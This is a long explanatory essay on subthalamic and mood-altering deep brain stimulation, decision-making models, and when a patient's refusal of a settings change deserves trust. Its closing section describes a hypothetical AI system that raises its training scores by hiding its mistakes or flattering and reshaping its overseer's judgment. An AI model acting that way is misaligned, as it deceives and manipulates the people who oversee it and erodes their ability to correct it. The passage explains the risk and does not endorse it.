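Both formulas come from averages involving the running total, *x*. The average of exp(−2*vx*) stays at 1 throughout the decision, because the drift and the noise change it by equal and opposite amounts. If the total ends at +*a* with probability *p* and at −*a* otherwise, then *p* exp(−2*va*) + (1 − *p*) exp(2*va*) = 1, and solving for *p* gives the first formula. The average total at the end is *a*(2*p* − 1), which equals *a* tanh(*va*). Since the total grows by *v* per unit of time on average, dividing that average by *v* gives the mean decision time.

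| Choice | Drift *v* | Threshold *a* | Chance of choosing A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.0 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.9 |
| Easy | 2 | 2 | Over 99.9% | 1.0 |
| Easy | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.5 |

Halving the threshold on the hard choice cuts decision time by more than two-thirds but raises the error rate from 12% to 27%. On the easy choice, it adds only about two errors per hundred decisions. A patient with a low threshold would therefore do well on obvious decisions but badly on close ones, which can include decisions about stimulation settings.

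Researchers estimate the drift and the threshold from a patient's response times and errors. They also estimate a "non-decision time" for seeing the stimulus and moving the hand. This separate estimate matters in Parkinson's disease because stimulation makes patients move faster, and a quicker button press could be mistaken for a quicker decision.

The subthalamic nucleus probably does more than set the decision threshold. Branam, Gold and Ding (2026), in *Distinct involvements of the subthalamic nucleus subpopulations in reward-biased decision-making in monkeys*, identified three groups of neurons there. The groups' activity was related in different ways to the build-up of evidence, the threshold and processes outside the decision. Many of the neurons also responded to expected reward. Current that reaches all of these cells could plausibly change more than how long a patient deliberates.

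### Faster choices when options conflict

In *Hold your horses*, Frank, Samanta and colleagues (2007) had patients learn by trial and error how often different symbols brought a reward, then choose between them. The choice is easy when one symbol brings a reward 80% of the time and the other 30%. Rates of 80% and 70% create more conflict, and people normally slow down.

The researchers tested one group of patients with their stimulators on and off, and another group, without implants, on and off their drugs. With stimulation on, patients sped up on the high-conflict choices. The drugs did not have this effect, but unlike stimulation, they made patients worse at learning from bad outcomes.

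Faster responses are not necessarily worse. Stimulation did not impair patients' ability to learn from losses, and a person who picks the 70% symbol over the 80% one loses little. In *Mechanisms Underlying Decision-Making as Revealed by Deep-Brain Stimulation*, Herz, Little and colleagues (2018) summarise this and similar work by saying that stimulation shortens difficult decisions, "sometimes resulting in suboptimal choices".

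Stimulation may make patients' judgments less accurate when they are under time pressure. Pote, Torkamani and colleagues (2016), in *Subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation induces impulsive action*, asked 12 patients to judge whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. When told to be fast, patients took an average of 485 milliseconds with stimulation on and 671 with it off. Their error rates were 11.9% and 7.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When told to be accurate, they made errors on about 4% of trials in either state. Stimulation lowered the fitted threshold, the amount of evidence patients needed before deciding, only when they were hurrying, and part of the gain in speed came from a shorter non-decision time.

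The Simon task shows more clearly when hasty errors occur. A person presses a left button for a green circle and a right button for a blue one, wherever the circle appears. A green circle on the right creates conflict because its position prompts the wrong hand. Bowersock, Wylie and colleagues (2025), in *Theta and beta power in the subthalamic nucleus responds to conflict*, gave this task to ten patients during implant surgery while recording from the nucleus. During recordings from its upper part, patients were correct on 89% of trials without conflict and 82% of trials with it. Among the fastest quarter of their responses on conflict trials, 71% were correct.

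Those patients made impulsive errors without therapeutic stimulation. If stimulation weakens the pause, it should add errors mainly among the fastest responses. Herz and colleagues' 2024 review describes three studies that tested this with the stimulator on and off. In two of them, stimulation increased errors among the fastest responses to conflict but not among slower ones. The third study was smaller and found a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant. Averaging over all trials could easily have hidden the effect.

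A more recent study, *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects* (Meyer, Albares and colleagues, 2026), examined restraint without a choice between hands. The 19 patients had to press a button when they saw a diamond and do nothing when they saw a cross. They responded faster with stimulation on, but they also pressed for the cross 9.3% of the time, compared with 7.1% with stimulation off. Thirteen patients made more of these errors under stimulation, five made fewer and one did not change.

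The increase was greater in patients whose current reached more of the fibres linking the nucleus to the supplementary motor area, a part of the cortex that helps start movements. The same fibres also seemed to be linked to faster responses, though less reliably. Meyer and colleagues warn that settings chosen to help a patient start moving may also make the patient more impulsive. A patient who disputes a change in settings could therefore be right about the benefit of a setting and also a little hastier because of it.

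### Stimulation for a tenth of a second

Patients are slower and less comfortable with the stimulator off, which can itself affect how they perform on these tasks. Herz and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2018 study by turning the current on and off many times within a session.

Seven patients completed the study soon after surgery. They judged the direction of moving dots. On easy trials, half the dots moved together, and on hard trials, 8% did. Without stimulation, patients took a median of 677 milliseconds longer on hard trials than on easy ones, and got 78% of hard trials right, compared with 98% of easy ones. Stimulation reduced the extra time by about 7% and had no detectable effect on accuracy.

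In one session, the researchers used closed-loop stimulation, which came on when beta activity, a rhythm in the nucleus, was high. Because the current was on at different moments in different trials, they could compare trials with and without it in each 100-millisecond window. Only current delivered 400 to 500 milliseconds after the dots appeared reduced the slowing on hard trials. In the fitted model, patients normally raised their decision threshold on hard trials, but not when the current was on during that window.

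High beta activity might have caused the difference instead of the current it triggered. To check, the researchers went back to the session without stimulation and marked when the device would have switched on. Patients' behaviour did not change at those moments. Stimulation had its effect while patients were presumably still working out how careful to be. If it simply released a brake on the response, the effect should have been strongest later, just before they pressed the button.

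Herz, Bange and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic control of decision and movement speed in the human basal ganglia*, repeated the approach in ten patients with bursts of about a quarter of a second that did not depend on beta activity. Before each trial, patients received an instruction to be either fast or accurate. Bursts 180 to 10 milliseconds before the dots appeared reduced the difference in reaction time between the two instructions, mainly by speeding up responses when patients had been told to be accurate. Bursts 330 to 460 milliseconds after the dots appeared affected the speed of the movement instead. Stimulation can therefore speed up a decision separately from the movement used to report it.

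The sensitive window was earlier in the second experiment, probably because patients already knew from the instruction how careful to be. In the first, they could not tell that a trial was hard until they had seen the dots. The vulnerable moment in a decision can therefore vary. Stimulation had no significant effect on accuracy in the second experiment either. Together, the two studies are good evidence that stimulating the nucleus can remove a person's usual caution, but they do not show that patients made worse choices as a result.

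### Null and opposite results

Other studies found no loss of control, and a few found an improvement. Mancini, Modugno and colleagues (2019), in *Unilateral Stimulation of Subthalamic Nucleus Does Not Affect Inhibitory Control*, tested 20 patients with an electrode on only one side of the brain. Patients reached towards a target and had to stop if a signal appeared. Those with a right-sided electrode needed about 259 milliseconds to cancel the movement with stimulation on and 258 with it off, while those with a left-sided electrode needed about 253 and 254. Healthy people needed 221. Earlier studies with the same task had found that stimulating both sides brought patients close to normal.

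Stopping tasks have given particularly inconsistent results. Herz and colleagues' review lists studies in which stimulation improved stopping, worsened it or made no overall difference. In one of the studies that found an improvement, stimulating the thalamus, a different brain target used to treat tremor, had the same benefit, which suggests that some patients stop better simply because their movement has improved.

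Stimulation may also have little effect when a decision doesn't require caution. In *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Does Not Affect the Decrease*, Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues (2018) studied how people lower their decision threshold the longer they take to choose, which keeps them from deliberating indefinitely. Stimulation did not alter this decrease when the task involved no conflict, time pressure or reward.

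Patients who respond early do not always have a lower fitted threshold. London, Pourfar and Mogilner (2019), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Induces Impulsive Responses*, played clicks in both ears of eight patients and asked which side had more. Patients answered before the sound ended on 43.5% of trials with stimulation on and 34.6% with it off. When the correct answer was "left", these early answers were 70% accurate with stimulation on and 80% with it off. Yet the fitted threshold fell in only two patients and rose in another two. London and colleagues found signs that stimulation brought the evidence patients had accumulated closer to the threshold, which could also make them answer too soon. The study had no washout period between the two conditions, so some effects of stimulation may have carried over.

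The position of the electrode may explain part of the disagreement. Scherrer, Smith and colleagues reviewed tests of self-control in *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (2020) and concluded that stimulating the lower part of the nucleus tends to impair self-control, while stimulating the upper part may improve it. Bowersock and colleagues found that one brain rhythm responded more strongly to conflict in the upper part, but another did not. The contacts that most often cause mania are also low in the nucleus, so a patient stimulated there could be both elated and hasty.

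Most of these studies had between 7 and 20 participants, and patients in the same study sometimes changed in opposite directions. The evidence suggests that stimulation makes patients modestly less cautious on average when options conflict or time is short, but this doesn't justify assuming that a particular patient is hasty because their stimulator is on.

### Why gambling usually improves after surgery

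Pathological gambling and compulsive shopping become much rarer after surgery, though they ought to become more common if stimulation makes people hasty. Scherrer and colleagues combined 12 studies of 582 patients and found that 28% had an impulse control disorder before surgery, compared with 6% six to twelve months afterward. Among the 162 patients who had a disorder beforehand, 86% improved and 68% recovered completely. Another 38 patients developed a disorder for the first time, although most of these cases were temporary.

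Lower drug doses probably account for much of this, but they do not explain why the hastiness seen in the laboratory does not lead to gambling. In a 2024 review, Herz and colleagues argue that "impulsive" covers different problems. A person can act before gathering enough evidence, or can gather plenty and give too much weight to a reward. Subthalamic stimulation mainly causes the first problem, while dopamine drugs contribute to the second by making people more sensitive to benefits than to costs and worse at learning from losses.

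The test results mostly fit this distinction. In the four studies of delayed rewards that Scherrer and colleagues reviewed, which included 108 patients, stimulation did not make people more likely to choose a small reward now over a larger one later. Four of five studies also found that it did not impair learning from losses. Haste might even protect some patients from gambling. Herz and colleagues suggest that people who decide quickly may fall back on habit, and people with Parkinson's disease are habitually cautious about risk. They give the example of a patient who gets up from a chair too fast despite poor balance, which is dangerous but does not involve craving a reward.

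In the drift diffusion model, haste is a low decision threshold, whereas an exaggerated view of a reward changes the drift. Raising the threshold gives a person more time to think, but this helps only if their evidence drifts towards the better choice. If it drifts towards a bad bet at a rate of 0.5, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 increases their chance of taking the bet from 73% to 88%.

Stimulation can also lead to reckless spending by causing mania, so the division between drugs and stimulation is not absolute. It is also unclear whether acting hastily on laboratory tasks leads to such problems. In 2013 Jahanshahi found no direct evidence linking poor control on these tasks to psychiatric trouble after surgery, and in 2026 Meyer and colleagues still said the clinical importance of their result needed further research.

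### A veto in seconds and a refusal that lasts for weeks

The decisions in these experiments usually took less than a few seconds, so the results are most relevant to a veto that a patient makes on the spot. Suppose a closed-loop stimulator lowers its current, and a patient who suddenly feels stiff grabs the handset to pause the automatic adjustment. Much as in the laboratory, the patient has an unpleasant prompt, feels urgency, and must choose between two options. Stimulation might make the patient pause the adjustment before considering whether the stiffness will pass.

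A laboratory choice is final once the person presses a button, but a patient who vetoes the automatic adjustment can usually turn it back on. A manufacturer could also cheaply reduce the risk of a hasty veto by having the handset prompt for confirmation after ten seconds. The delay would need an exception for a patient who is in pain or about to fall.

Haste poorly explains lasting refusals, such as Helen's refusal of a lower amplitude or the factory supervisor's months of resistance to adjustment. A patient whose own evidence favours accepting a reduction, with a drift of 0.5 and a threshold lowered to 1, has a 27% chance of refusing by mistake on any one occasion. If a clinician asks on three days and the answers are independent, the chance of three mistaken refusals is about 2%. Real answers are not independent, so a hasty first refusal could become a lasting one, but a low threshold would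 mostly make a patient's answers vary.

Elation, by contrast, can push a patient towards the same answer every time by making the benefits of a high setting look larger and the risks look smaller. Clinical studies of mania are therefore better evidence than reaction times about a refusal that lasts for weeks, even though they include only one clear case of a manic patient refusing a correction.

A neurologist can use this difference by asking Helen to sleep on the decision and revisit it the next day with her daughter present, which would protect her against haste with little downside. If she then accepted the reduction, her first refusal may have been a snap judgment. If she refused again, haste would be a less likely explanation, but the neurologist still wouldn't know whether she was elated or simply preferred the higher setting.

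### An experiment on decisions about stimulation

Patients did not make decisions about their own stimulators in any of these tasks. Researchers could study such decisions without making anyone manic. They would recruit perhaps 60 patients at several centres to examine differences between individuals. Each patient would need two settings that a clinician had already found safe and that controlled movement about equally well, one using a low contact in the nucleus and one using a higher contact. Patients would spend a day on each setting in random order, without knowing which was active, and testing would begin only once their movement and mood ratings had settled.

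On each day, patients would see 40 small changes in stimulation on a screen, half of them increases and half reductions, with the likely effect of each on tremor, energy and sleep. They would have three seconds to accept or refuse half of the offers, and would have to wait a minute before answering the rest. The researchers would then make a few of the accepted changes, chosen at random, for ten minutes each, so that the answers had real consequences. As a comparison, patients would make equally difficult choices that did not involve the stimulator, such as which of two appointments to take.

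| What drives the answers | Expected pattern | Effect of waiting a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | Quick answers often conflict with the patient's own slower ones, for increases and reductions alike | The conflict mostly disappears |
| Raised mood | The patient refuses reductions and accepts increases | Little change, or a stronger preference |
| Concern about movement | The patient refuses any change likely to worsen movement, whichever setting is active | Little change |

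Researchers must offer increases as well as reductions, because with reductions alone they could not tell a patient who refuses everything too quickly from one who wants more current. With both kinds of offer, the drift diffusion model could estimate whether the active setting changed the threshold, the drift or both.

At the end of each day, patients would also choose which setting to live with for the following week and explain why. The researchers would ask again two days later, before acting on the answer. An assessor who did not know the setting would judge the patient's decision-making capacity both times. This part would come closest to Helen's situation, though each patient would give only a few answers.

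Patients would have to consent in advance, be free to stop at any time and have a psychiatrist on call. The researchers would exclude anyone who was already manic and end a session if a patient's mood rose sharply, so the experiment would miss the most disputed refusals. A study like the one by Prange and colleagues could capture those refusals if clinicians recorded every change they offered, the patient's first answer, their mood at the time and their answer a week later. These records would show how often manic patients refuse and how long their refusals last.

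## Does it matter if changing mood is the purpose of the device?

When stimulation for Parkinson's disease makes a patient elated, the elation is a side effect, and a clinician can treat it as a reason to check the settings. Stimulation for depression is meant to improve mood, so a better mood is not in itself a warning sign. If the patient then refuses to have the stimulation reduced, the psychiatrist has to work out whether the patient is protecting a recovery or has become too elated to judge. This problem has arisen with two patients who had obsessive-compulsive disorder.

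### Two patients who preferred a happier setting

Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins published the better-known case in 2012, and Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* gives a fuller account of it. The patient was a 33-year-old German man who also had severe anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, had helped his symptoms. When his battery needed replacing, Synofzik, a neurologist, tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10.

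| Amplitude | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Near normal | Near normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts. The next day the man asked for more, because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and told him that permanent rapture might be unhealthy, since people need room for their moods to respond to events. The man gave in and went home. After a while he stopped coming to his checkups, and the clinic lost track of him.

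The patient was asking for more current, so Synofzik could refuse and leave the stimulation unchanged. The patient also asked while his mood was near normal, so elation did not directly prompt the request, although he remembered how 4 volts had felt.

Synofzik and his colleagues did not object in principle to using stimulation to make people happier, even healthy people. But they objected that nobody had shown a lasting benefit, that the harm could be severe and that the treatment was expensive. They also warned that a small change in settings can turn a pleasant state into hypomania, as the step from 4 to 5 volts suggests.

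The man had a stronger case than this suggests, because four volts not only made him happier but also removed his anxiety, which was one of the problems his doctors were treating. But ratings from a single session could not show how he would behave after a week at that level. A supervised trial at 3.5 volts might have been a reasonable compromise. Refusing outright was also risky, because a patient who leaves the clinic may find another doctor who will raise the voltage without knowing his history.

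The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys described the other patient, a young Dutch woman, in a 2007 newspaper interview. Her compulsions had not eased after surgery, but on one setting she suddenly felt very happy, and she asked Denys to keep it. He answered that his job was to rid her of her complaints, "not to make you happy", and switched the stimulator off.

Her case is closer to Helen's than the German man's is, because she was refusing a change. Denys overrode her veto. His account is only a few sentences long and does not establish whether she was hypomanic or had decision-making capacity.

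The ethicist Maartje Schermer thought Denys was probably right to stop, but did not fully accept his reason. Denys held that doctors should relieve suffering, not provide happiness. Schermer replied that this depends on how health is defined. A happy woman with unchanged compulsions is no healthier if health means normal functioning, but she might be if it means being able to reach the goals that matter most to her. Doctors also prescribe beta blockers for stage fright and perform cosmetic surgery, although this does not prove that they should.

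Schermer gave more weight to whether the woman was really better off. The current caused her happiness, but nothing in her life had improved to give her a reason for it. Schermer compared her with users of the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary machine, which gives people any experience they want. Nozick thought most people would refuse to spend their lives attached to it, because they want to actually do things, as well as have the experience of doing them. Still, Schermer accepted that a well-informed patient might prefer artificial happiness to being disabled and miserable, and that a doctor who overruled her might then be paternalistic.

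Schermer also thought the woman's wish could be autonomous, provided she knew that the stimulation had caused her happiness and approved of that. But Schermer argued that autonomy protects patients from unwanted interference and does not entitle them to treatment. This argument works well for the German man but badly for the Dutch woman, because her stimulator was already on and switching it off was itself an interference.

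Denys could have given her the better reason that he had not yet found a setting that relieved her compulsions, and that leaving the stimulator alone would have meant giving up the search. He could have offered to return to the setting that made her happy if nothing else worked. Her happiness might also have been useful information. *Effective Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Requires Clinical Expertise* found that clinicians adjusting these devices look for changes in emotion and engagement as well as behaviour, and form their judgment over many sessions.

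### When low mood is the illness

Denys's distinction between relieving complaints and making people happy is harder to draw in depression, and researchers disagree about how far to raise a patient's mood. Mayberg, an American neurologist who worked with a surgeon on the first study of stimulation for severe depression, published in 2005, told Nautilus that she takes patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. She stimulates an area that becomes active when people think of something sad. Schlaepfer, who co-wrote the German case report, thinks the central symptom is an inability to feel pleasure, so he stimulates the reward system.

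Mayberg expects patients stimulated there to demand more and more current. A 1986 case report gives some support for this. An American woman with an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain could adjust the current herself and found that it gave her erotic pleasure. She spent whole days stimulating herself, neglected her family and developed an open sore on the finger she used. Schlaepfer replies that he has never seen hypomania in patients whose medial forebrain bundle he stimulates, and that too much current at worst makes them feel as if they have drunk too much coffee.

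The disagreement matters for a later veto because a clinician who aims to remove pain can stop when the pain has gone, but pleasure has no obvious stopping point. If the aim is pleasure, the patient and the clinic need to agree before surgery on how much is enough.

Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen argue in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* that severe depression may already have taken away the autonomy that critics fear stimulation will damage. They start from Frankfurt's distinction between the desires that move people to act and their wishes about which desires should move them. A depressed woman may sincerely wish to get up, go to work and see her friends, but stay in bed because she cannot carry out her decisions. If stimulation restores her energy and interest, she can do what she already wanted to do.

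The early studies offer some evidence for this. Beeker and colleagues report that about half the patients in the main studies responded, and that even some who did not respond made new friends or went back to part-time work. Beeker and colleagues regard autonomy as a matter of degree, so they would accept a slight increase in impulsiveness if the patient became more independent overall.

On this argument, a patient who refuses a reduction in stimulation may be defending her ability to run her own life, which is a strong reason to listen to her. But she could be able to act on her decisions and still judge poorly whether to keep the stimulation as it is. For example, she could be back at work and mildly hypomanic. The argument also assumes that stimulation doesn't change her underlying wishes, which is in dispute when a patient's priorities change.

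The benefits are less certain than the early studies suggest. The review *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* describes two large trials that researchers ended early because interim results showed no significant difference between active stimulation and a control condition. Schlaepfer and Coenen have also received grants or fees from companies that make stimulators. According to Miao (2026), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, researchers are beginning to explore similar technology for cognitive enhancement in healthy people. The argument would not apply to them, because they have no lost autonomy to restore.

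### How a closed loop regulates mood

With an ordinary stimulator, the clinician asks how the patient feels and adjusts the settings. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, a paper on the ethics of neural implants, points out that a closed-loop stimulator replaces the patient's assessment with recordings from the brain. The device can respond much faster, but the patient's opinion no longer guides each adjustment.

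*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) reported the first individual depression treatment of this kind. The patient was a 36-year-old woman who had been severely depressed since childhood. Drugs and electroconvulsive therapy had not helped her.

The researchers first needed a signal, so surgeons placed ten temporary electrodes in areas involved in emotion on both sides of her brain. The team recorded continuously for ten days, during which she rated her symptoms 335 times.

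Next, to link the signal to her mood, they sorted her ratings into periods of high and low symptoms and trained an algorithm to tell the two apart using 35 recordings, each 15 minutes long. Using only fast "gamma" activity in the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, the algorithm was right about 77% of the time. Its training data included how bad she felt, but not whether she had good reason to feel that way.

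The team also used the temporary electrodes to find where to stimulate. Stimulating part of the reward pathway on the right side of her brain improved her symptoms in 11 of 13 trials. Surgeons then implanted a permanent NeuroPace stimulator, a device doctors already use to detect and interrupt epileptic seizures. One lead recorded from the amygdala, and another stimulated the reward pathway.

Whenever gamma activity crossed a fixed threshold, the device delivered six seconds of current at 1 milliamp, which was too weak for her to feel. At 2 milliamps she noticed the current, and in some trials it helped her less. The device detected the signal an average of 468 times a day, but the researchers limited it to 300 bursts a day, or 30 minutes of current in total, so that evening stimulation would not disturb her sleep. If detections came at a steady rate through a 16-hour day starting at 7 a.m.,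 she would receive a burst about every two minutes and reach the limit soon after 5 p.m.

Her score on a standard depression scale, where higher is worse, fell from 33 to 14 after 12 days of treatment. Several months later it was below 10, which counts as remission. This was striking because other treatments had failed her, but she was the only patient, there was no control group, and her clinicians sometimes knew when the current was on. Scangos and colleagues said only a randomised trial could show whether the method worked.

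### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Few groups have followed. In *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, Langbein, Boddeti and colleagues (2025) found 583 articles, but only five met their criteria. Those five covered depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and binge eating.

The largest recent result comes from Zhejiang University in China, where a team announced a closed-loop system called DeepAxtiv in November 2026. It chooses a target for each patient, estimates depressive symptoms from brain activity and adjusts the stimulation settings. According to Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026), all six patients in the trial responded and five reached remission, with effects appearing within one to eight weeks. The team compares this with international averages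 for depression stimulation of 54% response and 41% remission, usually after one to two years.

Inside BCI points out that the trial was tiny and had no control group, so the stimulation may not explain all of the improvement. The best evidence that it had an effect comes from one 30-year-old woman, whose symptoms changed markedly when the team switched off her stimulation and eased again when they restored it, though she may have known when it was off. If the effect is real, she would have an excellent reason to refuse a reduction.

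A larger controlled trial, Abbott's TRANSCEND study, is under way in the United States. Surgeons implant stimulators in about 100 adults with depression but switch on only half of the devices, according to Daily Bruin's *UCLA researchers may be able to treat depression by stimulating the brain* (2026). In April 2026, the FDA allowed another American company, Motif Neurotech, to begin a first trial of a much smaller implant.

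No deep brain stimulator has yet been approved for depression. The FDA's 2025 approval of automatic adjustment applies to Parkinson's disease. The company behind DeepAxtiv plans to begin trials for Chinese approval in 2027, according to the business news report *治疗难治性抑郁症，浙大脑机接口研究团队有了新突破* (邹, 2026). An industry specialist quoted there warns that some depressed patients with ordinary stimulators have shown signs of mania during follow-up. Schlaepfer's experience may therefore not hold for every target or clinic.

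### Consent to each change, to a range or to a goal

Nadia, an invented patient, is a 41-year-old translator with severe depression. She has a closed-loop stimulator like the one Scangos and colleagues used. She consented before surgery, while she was depressed, and the device has since acted on her mood hundreds of times a day. She could have agreed to one of three things.

| Form of consent | What Nadia agrees to | Advantage | Weakness |
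|---|---|---|---|
| To each change | Every burst, before the device delivers it | She can refuse any burst | Hundreds of requests a day would make the device unusable |
| To a range | Up to 300 six-second bursts a day at no more than 1 milliamp | Anyone can compare the device's log with the limits | The same current may affect her differently as her brain or her life changes |
| To a goal | Whatever stimulation keeps her well enough to work and see friends | Clinicians can adapt the treatment as they learn | Someone must judge whether she has reached the goal, and stimulation may influence her own answer |

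Asking the patient to consent to each change would best preserve her veto, but it would defeat the purpose of an automatic device. Clinicians could still ask for her consent to the few decisions they make themselves, such as raising the maximum current, moving the trigger threshold or retraining the model.

Consent to a range is the natural choice for a simple device, but the range only limits the current, and Nadia cares about the effects. Suppose that after six months she is no longer depressed, but she notices that she never stays angry with her brother, who keeps borrowing money from her. In the evenings she sometimes starts to worry that the device is making her too placid. The worry raises the signal in her amygdala, the device delivers a burst of stimulation, and the worry passes. She tells her psychiatrist at her next appointment that everything is fine.

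Every burst was within the range she had accepted. But she agreed to treatment for depression, and the device may also be reducing the distress that would have led her to complain. In Parkinson's disease the concern is that stimulation makes a patient refuse a change, while here it might keep a patient from objecting at all.

No study has shown this happening, but it is plausible, because in the woman whom Scangos and colleagues treated, the signal followed anxiety as well as depression. A closed-loop device can also respond to ordinary thoughts. In a trial of another adaptive device, one person with tremor found that just paying attention to their hands set off the stimulation, a fault the clinical team was trying to correct.

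Consent to a goal would give Nadia firmer grounds for complaint, since she could say she had never agreed to become placid. It would also suit a system like DeepAxtiv, which changes its own settings. But she and others must be able to check whether the goal has been met. If the clinic defines success by the brain signal, the device could meet the target while she was unhappy with her life. If the clinic relies on her mood ratings, it is using a measure that the device also influences. Beeker and colleagues point out that standard depression scales can miss improvements such as going back to work, and they recommend that patients set their own goals. Nadia might write that she wants to work three days a week and be able to argue with her brother.

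The best arrangement for her would probably combine a goal, so that her clinicians know what the stimulation is for, with a range that limits what they or the device could do to reach it. Her consent could lapse after a year unless she renewed it, and she would need to consent again if the clinic changed the target or the model.

Nadia would also need a way to object before the feeling passes. Her handset could have a button that records the time and a short spoken note without stopping the treatment. If her psychiatrist found twenty notes about feeling too placid, he or she could no longer rely only on Nadia's statement that everything was fine. The psychiatrist could play her the notes and ask about them, much as someone might show a patient an advance instruction the patient once wrote. A second button should stop the stimulation, because Nadia needs to be able to act on an objection as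 well as record it.

### Working with a device that adjusts itself

Goering, Klein, Dougherty and Widge raised a similar concern in 2017, that a closed-loop device regulating mood might leave the person out of the process, in a part of life where conscious control seems central to being an agent. They did not conclude that relying on a device is bad in itself. On their relational account, people become who they are and act as they do partly through their relationships with others, so needing support is normal. They judge support by whether it helps a person pursue their own ends.

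This account explains what could be wrong in Nadia's case even if she is healthier. A friend who noticed that she was upset might calm her down but would also ask what the matter was, whereas the stimulator only calms her down.

Critics have questioned the account's foundations. *Neuroessentialism in discussions about the impact of closed loop technologies*, a reply, asks for clearer concepts of agency and identity. In their reply, which appears in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New publication by Christian Ineichen and Markus Christen*, Ineichen and Christen begin instead with how psychiatric illness affects agency. Their title refers to "hypo- and hyperagentic" states, in which people have too little agency or too much. Depression fits the first description and mania the second, so a device that relieved Nadia's depression could make her manic.

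In *Deep brain stimulation and relational agency*, Bluhm and Cabrera discuss the related idea that users sometimes have to "negotiate and collaborate with their stimulators". They expect closed loops to change the kinds of relationship users can have with their devices. A patient with an ordinary stimulator can raise the current, notice the effect and turn it down again. Nadia cannot feel the bursts, so she has little basis for negotiating with her stimulator.

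Other people may have to supply the missing conversation. *The Role of Family Members in Psychiatric Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, an interview study, found that relatives help patients make sense of changes and fit them into their lives, even when everyone expected and welcomed the changes. One participant recovered enough to look after her ageing partner, which reversed their roles. Nadia's brother would be a poor choice for this because he benefits from her being placid.

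Patients in trials have mostly been untroubled. For *Participant perceptions of changes in psychosocial domains* (2023), Merner, Kostick-Quenet and colleagues interviewed 21 people from five trials of adaptive stimulation, before treatment and about six months after surgery. Eighteen described gains in autonomy, such as managing daily tasks or having more choice about their lives. Sixteen clearly said the treatment had not changed their willingness to take risks, and nobody regretted having the treatment. The few unwanted changes included stronger emotions, more anxiety and talkativeness after an adjustment, and most soon passed.

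The interviewers also asked how participants felt about a device that changes its stimulation automatically. Seventeen had no concerns. Two wanted to be able to switch it on and off in case of sudden side effects, and two thought they reacted too strongly to changes in stimulation to be good candidates. Nobody said they felt like a robot, a common worry in the ethics literature.

These answers are reassuring about adaptive devices in general, but we can learn little from them about Nadia's. Only five of the 21 participants had obsessive-compulsive disorder, the rest had movement disorders or Tourette syndrome, and none was in a trial for depression. Some participants had not yet received adaptive stimulation when they answered. Merner and colleagues did not interview relatives, and they note that patients and caregivers sometimes disagree about such changes. If a device did make people less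 inclined to object, interviewing only its users would be a poor way to find out.

### When a veto deserves more trust

Suppose Nadia has been well for a year and sleeps normally. Her psychiatrist proposes reducing the stimulation to see whether she still needs it, and she refuses. The device has affected her mood, and she is in that mood when she refuses. But she asked for that change, had reasons for wanting it beforehand, and has reached the goals she wrote down. Her refusal deserves more trust than Helen's, because Helen never asked for a change in her mood.

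Her depression complicates the comparison because she set her goals while she was ill, and a depressed person may be so desperate for relief that she gives little thought to what else might change. Her refusal is more convincing if she confirmed the goals after she began to recover and can still say what she dislikes about the treatment.

The advantage disappears if her mood goes beyond what she wanted. If she is sleeping four hours a night and has taken on more translation work than she could finish in a year, her refusal is as doubtful as Helen's. It may even be harder to question, because her psychiatrist has been hoping to see her cheerful and busy, and could easily mistake the start of hypomania for the treatment working. In a Parkinson's clinic, the same behaviour would look out of place. The psychiatrist and patient therefore need to agree in advance on signs of too much improvement,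 as well as signs of relapse.

Whether a veto goes against the stimulator's effect matters more than whether the device is meant to change mood. If Nadia asks for fewer bursts because she feels too placid, the stimulation probably didn't prompt her request, since it tends to make her less troubled. Her psychiatrist should check that she isn't relapsing, because depression can also make people lose faith in a treatment that works. If she is still well, her objection is better evidence of what she wants than months of saying that everything is fine.

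## AI systems that influence the people who oversee them

Nadia's stimulator affects the mood in which she would judge it. An AI system can similarly affect its overseer, the person who judges, corrects or can stop it, through words instead of electrical current.

Omar, a hypothetical water company employee, oversees an AI system that decides which pipes to repair first. The system sends him a report every week, which he scores out of 10. He can also veto a repair plan or have the system switched off. The company uses his scores to train the system.

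### How training can reward changing the overseer

Developers train chatbots in much the same way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its predictions as the reward for training the chatbot. Developers now also use other material, such as examples generated from written principles, but human feedback remains central.

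Omar's system can raise its scores by planning repairs better, by hiding its mistakes, or by changing what he considers a good report. The company records only the score, so the training rewards all three in the same way.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose one report happens to praise Omar's judgment, and he scores it a point higher than usual. Training then makes similar praise more likely. If he comes to expect praise, and reports without it start to seem cold, training will favour praise even more strongly. A model can also learn such techniques by imitation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that language models learn from internet text, some of which is manipulative.

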